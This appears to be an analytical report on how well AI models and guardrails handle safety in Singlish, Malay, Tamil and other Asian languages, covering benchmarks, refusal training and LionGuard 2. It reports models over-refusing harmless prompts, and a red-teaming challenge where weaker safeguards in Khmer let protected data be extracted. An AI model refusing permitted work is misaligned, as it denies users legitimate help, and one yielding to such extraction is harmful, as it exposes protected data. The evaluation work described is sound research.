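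### The joint test by AI safety institutes

In the 2025 exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, Singapore led a group of government institutes and offices from Japan, Kenya and several other places. The teams gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 the same requests in ten languages, including Malay and Mandarin but not Tamil. The requests concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (trying to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Human annotators made the final decision on whether an answer was acceptable.

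On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Because the prompts were translations of one another, this comparison is fairer than SGToxicGuard's, and it suggests a real but moderate gap, with exceptions. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best language by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. The Canadian team found that a model was as likely to fail only in English as only in Cantonese.

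The exercise based its results on a single run and had few annotators for most languages. Because it relied mainly on existing tests written in English, it provides more evidence about familiar harms in other languages than about local ones.

### IndicSafe

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages, including Tamil. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

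The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.98% for Grok-3 to 49.52% for the much older Qwen1.5. It was 2.63% for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.28% for Llama 4 and 20.70% for GPT-4o mini. Under the judge's instructions, factual errors also counted as unsafe, so the weakest models' scores partly reflect poor factual accuracy.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also emphasise that a prompt received the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. These disagreements can be harmless, as when a prompt gets a safe answer in Hindi and a refusal in Odia. The team also cut off every answer at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Many models need more tokens per word in Indian scripts than in English, so the limit may have left more answers incomplete in some languages, and the judge could label those ambiguous.

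Some models refused many harmless prompts. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of those in Punjabi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% of those in Telugu. The judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, with Tamil at 0.64. The published tables give no scores for English, so IndicSafe shows that models behave unevenly across South Asian languages but does not measure how far these languages lag behind English.

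### Newer models

For most models, the safety gap between English and other widely used languages now looks small. Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, gave 14 models harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored each answer from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. For 12 of the models, the average score was 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone, which implies a drop of about 0.04 in the other three. The largest drop was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3, a model trained on many languages, dropped by 0.07, which Naphade takes as a sign that multilingual training does not automatically bring multilingual safety.

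The remaining two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores in every language because their providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. The scores therefore do not show how the models themselves would have answered. The test also did not measure how many harmless requests those filters block.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of harmless ones. These figures combine results in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so they could hide worse results in one language. However, *Section 8*, a third-party digest of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, mentions minimal differences between the same seven languages.

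None of these tests of newer models covers Singlish, Malay or Tamil, so the improvement may not extend to the languages in which SGToxicGuard found the most harm. A follow-up exercise described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA officials said the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English. One participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data in English, but got it immediately in Khmer with a simple question.

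## What Lee proposes and how Singapore's government uses the work

Lee and researchers at GovTech trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Singlish and built LionGuard 2, a filter that GovTech now offers to government agencies. Lee advises organisations to test AI systems in local languages before using them. In June 2026 he also argued that local models and expertise would protect Singapore if it lost access to foreign AI. The government already does some of what he recommends, but its published guidance on testing is advisory.

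### Training a model to refuse in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) retrained a version of SEA-LION that had no specific safety training. The model is a variant of Meta's Llama 3, and the team notes that only 3% of Llama 3's fine-tuning data was in languages other than English. Lee is the only one of the paper's six authors from outside GovTech.

They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model prompts with suitable answers and makes those answers more probable. The other two methods also use bad answers. Both depend on how far training has changed the probability of an answer:

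r = log(probability of the answer now / probability before this stage of training)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and raises r for the good one relative to the bad one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers, each labelled good or bad. It borrows from a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about how people value gains and losses. With good and bad answers weighted equally, as in this study, its objective is to minimise the average of

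loss for a good answer = 1 − σ(β(r − z₀))

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Every loss starts at 0.5. Training lowers it by making good answers more likely and bad answers less likely.

The prompts came from comments on a Singapore web forum and local Reddit communities. The team put each comment into a template, such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. GPT-4o wrote refusals of the harmful prompts, and SEA-LION's original answers were the bad examples. The harmless prompts had only one answer each, so the team could use them for KTO but not for DPO.

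Lim and colleagues then tested the models on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts that they had kept out of training:

| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SEA-LION) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
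| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement. Adding KTO gave the best balance, but only with harmless prompts in the training data. Without them, as the last row shows, KTO made the model refuse far too much, as DPO did. A model trained only on harmful prompts at this stage can lower its loss by refusing everything.

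### What the 99% figure measures

Lim and colleagues report that their best model reduced toxicity in Singlish by 99%, but in their results toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. The 99% figure fits the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, which fell from 90.7% to 0.4%.

The two measures also overlap. If the model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts and gave toxic answers to 8.7%, at least 8.3% of its answers counted as both refusals and toxic. Some of these answers may have repeated an offensive word while refusing and set off the toxicity classifier. Others may have opened with a refusal and then complied. The classifier was the first version of LionGuard, which later scored an F1 of only 58.4 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, so the toxicity rates are approximate.

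The templates may have made the task easier. The team wrote 21 but used only 11 for harmless prompts, because the other ten tended to produce harmful answers even when the comment was harmless. If the test prompts followed the same split, a model could learn to refuse whenever it saw one of those ten templates, whatever the comment said, and the test would count those refusals as successes.

Training somewhat reduced general ability. The average score on six standard tests fell by 2.9%, which Lim and colleagues call negligible, but the score for following instructions fell by 9%, from 78.7 to 71.5. Using KTO without SFT avoided this loss but led to fewer refusals of harmful prompts.

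The training also reduced toxic answers on ToxiGen, an English test set, from 19.5% to 5.9%. This raises the possibility that safety training in English would carry over to Singlish just as well. Lim and colleagues did not train a comparison model on English safety data, so their study shows that local training works but not that the data had to be local. They also did not test Chinese, Malay or Tamil.

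### LionGuard 2

In the experiments on the filter, Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on Singaporean comments alone, on public English datasets alone and on both. The average F1 was 80.3 with the local comments, 45.3 with the English data and 81.5 with both. This is the best evidence in Lee's work that local data matter, but the final training set had about six times as many local texts as English ones, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

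LionGuard 2 first uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to convert a text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier built by the team then uses these numbers to score the text for each of six kinds of harm and for whether it is unsafe overall. For some harms, it gives separate scores for two levels of severity.

The classifier has 0.85 million parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns, compared with 8 billion in LlamaGuard 3. It can be retrained on an ordinary processor in under two minutes, while retraining LlamaGuard 3 for a pilot test took 16 hours on a powerful graphics chip. In that test, the retrained LlamaGuard 3 scored 89.8 on RabakBench's Singlish texts and the small classifier scored 85.8.

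Tan and colleagues compared the finished filter with commercial and open rivals on RabakBench and on 391 difficult cases written by native speakers:

| Language | RabakBench: LionGuard 2 | RabakBench: best rival | Native speakers' cases: LionGuard 2 | Native speakers' cases: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 88.1 | 69.6 (Amazon) | not tested | not tested |
| Chinese | 87.8 | 69.7 (OpenAI) | 85.0 | 82.6 (Microsoft Azure) |
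| Malay | 78.4 | 74.0 (Google) | 81.4 | 73.1 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Tamil | 66.6 | 73.4 (Google) | 41.1 | 62.9 (Google) |

One of the paper's tables reverses the Chinese and Malay columns. The order here matches another of its tables and Thian's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*.

The RabakBench scores are less impressive than they look, because a filter that flags everything would score about 87. Scores on the native speakers' cases are more informative. They are weighted averages of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones, so flagging everything would score only about 76 in Chinese or Malay. LionGuard 2 scores higher than that in both languages.

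It also no longer has a clear lead. Its four RabakBench scores average 80.2, slightly below the averages of the newer general guardrails Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which both score higher in Malay and Tamil.

LionGuard 2 has a serious weakness in Tamil. It classified only 40.7% of the native speakers' Tamil cases correctly, which is worse than guessing. Its training data contain Chinese, Malay and Tamil only where they occur naturally in Singlish, so it relies on the embeddings to carry what it learned across languages. OpenAI's embeddings place English sentences much further from their Tamil translations than from their Malay or Chinese ones. But other embeddings that place English and Tamil closer together gave lower scores, so distance does not fully explain the weakness.

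The team tried to remedy this by adding training texts that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil, but the F1 score on RabakBench's Tamil texts fell from 66.5 to 23.1. The team suspects that GPT-4o mini's translations of abusive texts lose the toxicity or get the context wrong. This is evidence against translating existing safety data as a cheap alternative, at least for Tamil with that translator.

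GovTech runs LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, its platform for testing and protecting government AI applications. Public-sector developers can use it to check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Tan and colleagues recommend adding human oversight when the stakes are high. Their published results all come from test sets, so they do not measure how often the filter makes mistakes in live services.

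### Testing before purchase

Lee ended his August 2025 talk by advising buyers to compare guardrails on RabakBench by language and "require passing scores before deployment". He then advised them to install the best guardrail and stress-test the whole system with the tasks from SGToxicGuard.

Lee's slides do not specify a passing score. F1 alone would be a poor choice, since a filter that flags everything could pass. A buyer would also need a limit on how many harmless texts the filter may flag, and a separate pass mark for each language so that a good Singlish score cannot offset a failure in Tamil. Because RabakBench is public, vendors can train on it, so a careful buyer would keep some test cases private.

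The closest match in government to Lee's proposal is GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*. It gives models a sample of harmful prompts from RabakBench, a test set Lee co-wrote, and reports the percentage that each model refuses. The models are tested in four roles, including a physics tutor and a career adviser. However, GovTech uses RabakBench to test models, while Lee recommends it for testing guardrails and SGToxicGuard for testing models. The refusal score also does not penalize models for refusing harmless requests.

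GovTech was interested in localisation before Lee became involved. Foo and Khoo (2025) wrote *LionGuard*, which describes the first version of the filter, without him, and they already called most safety tuning and moderation "Western-centric". Lee and the agency have probably influenced each other.

IMDA, which ran the red-teaming challenge, holds similar views. Its *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* criticises safety frameworks built on English benchmarks and Western data. It promotes Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that combines standard tests with automated red-teaming, and AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for assessing AI systems. It also quotes Lam Kwok Yan, who directs a national research centre on digital trust and advises testing cultural acceptability in a familiar language first and other languages afterwards, because doing both at once can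 give misleading results.

IMDA names SUTD as a partner in a Moonshot test of an AI tutor, but it does not mention Lee or his test sets. The title slide of Lee's talk has IMDA's initials on it, which suggests that he gave his advice to people connected with the agency. Neither fact shows that IMDA adopted his advice.

### Whether any of this is binding

GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) says that agencies "can start with" its playbook, test applications with a tool called Litmus and add guardrails with another called Sentinel. These steps are advisory, though individual agencies may have stricter internal rules.

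The national frameworks are also guidance. Lee Li Ying (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, describes the current frameworks as reference guides for businesses and AI Verify as a toolkit to help companies check their systems. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's.

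In October, the government was considering stricter rules because AI systems were becoming more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Any new rules may therefore have little to do with language.

### The argument from resilience

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and the company said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. In a Straits Times article, *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee (2026) used the episode to argue that Singapore depends too heavily on a few foreign providers.

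Lee wants organisations in Singapore to design services that can switch between models. Simple questions might go to a small open or local model and harder ones to a frontier model, while officials would handle anything sensitive. He does not want Singapore to build its own frontier models, but he asks it to treat open and regional models such as SEA-LION as "strategic public goods", to which universities, companies and agencies contribute datasets, benchmarks and safety evaluations. He does not want Singapore to turn foreign companies away either, but he wants partnerships with them to also train local engineers and safety evaluators.

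The argument for resilience is separate from the one about safety. A model that is safe in Tamil can still become unavailable overnight, and full control by Singapore would not guarantee that a model never writes hateful tweets. Resilience also does not require local data, because an agency could fall back on an American or Chinese model it had already downloaded.

The two aims can even conflict. Of the six models in SGToxicGuard, SEA-LION was the easiest to lead into hateful replies, so a service that fell back on an untested regional model might stay online but become less safe. The local evaluators Lee calls for could partly address this by testing the fallback model before it is needed.

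Open models also carry a risk that his article does not discuss. In October 2026, Teo warned that malicious users can download such models and run them independently, which makes it easier to bypass safeguards and hide misuse (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). Lim and colleagues could add refusals to SEA-LION because it can be retrained, which also means others can remove them. But stronger open models are already available, so supporting a small regional one probably adds little to this risk.

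LionGuard 2 has the kind of dependence that Lee warns about, because its classifier does not work without OpenAI's embeddings. If OpenAI changed or withdrew them, GovTech would have to choose another embedding model and retrain. Retraining is quick, but in the team's comparison the best alternative scored 64.2 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, 24 points lower than OpenAI's embeddings.

GovTech's *LionGuard* page now offers two other versions. LionGuard 2.1 switches to Google's Gemini embeddings, so it still depends on a foreign provider. LionGuard 2-lite uses EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that developers can download and run themselves once they accept its licence. The lite version fits Lee's advice best because Google cannot switch off a copy that an agency already holds.

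### Who decides which norms count

A local filter needs someone to define local norms. For RabakBench and LionGuard 2, the team relied on six annotators and on three American LLMs chosen because they agreed with the annotators. The team instructed the LLMs to flag text that promotes socially condemned behaviour, even if it is legal. Six people are too few to establish what Singaporeans condemn, particularly on matters where age groups or religious communities differ.

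When cleaning LionGuard 2's training data, the team discarded every text on which the LLMs disagreed, because this gave better scores. This adds to the problem, since those texts probably included many on which people disagree too, so the filter learned mainly from clear examples.

What counts as hate speech depends heavily on the authority chosen to define it. The team took its eight protected traits from Singapore's constitution and fair employment guidelines, so abuse about sexuality counts only as an insult. An agency that blocked hate speech but tolerated insults would let such abuse through.

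Foreign guardrails also contain norms, which companies chose with even less input from Singaporeans. Tan and colleagues at least published their categories and instructions, so critics can see and challenge them. An agency can also use the separate scores, for example, to block illegal content while allowing content that is merely frowned upon. The government service serves only internal government applications, so it does not restrict what Singaporeans post elsewhere.

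These are good reasons to prefer a published local standard to an unexplained foreign one, but they do not make the six annotators representative. GovTech would need more annotators from each community for that, and it could publish how often they disagree.

### Whether other communities can afford their own tests

Singapore is a rich country with a government agency that employs AI researchers. Many language communities have neither advantage, so building a separate test for each may not be feasible.

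Others can reuse the method behind RabakBench, which needs relatively little human labour because LLMs do most of the labelling and translation. Training a filter like LionGuard 2 also takes little compute once the labelled texts exist.

So far the team has shown this only for Singapore, where conditions were favourable. Busy web forums supplied the Singlish texts, and language professionals were available to check translations. The LLMs also handled Singlish well enough for their labels to agree with those of human annotators, which is less likely for a language with little English in it. The method may therefore work worst for the communities that most need a cheap one. Even in Singapore, the Tamil translations were the weakest.

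Sharing labelled texts between countries would reduce the cost, as Lee's proposal for public goods implies. Singapore could use Tamil texts collected in India, and Malaysia could use Singapore's Malay texts. But a text that is acceptable in one country may not be in another, so each country would still have to pay its own people to check the labels.
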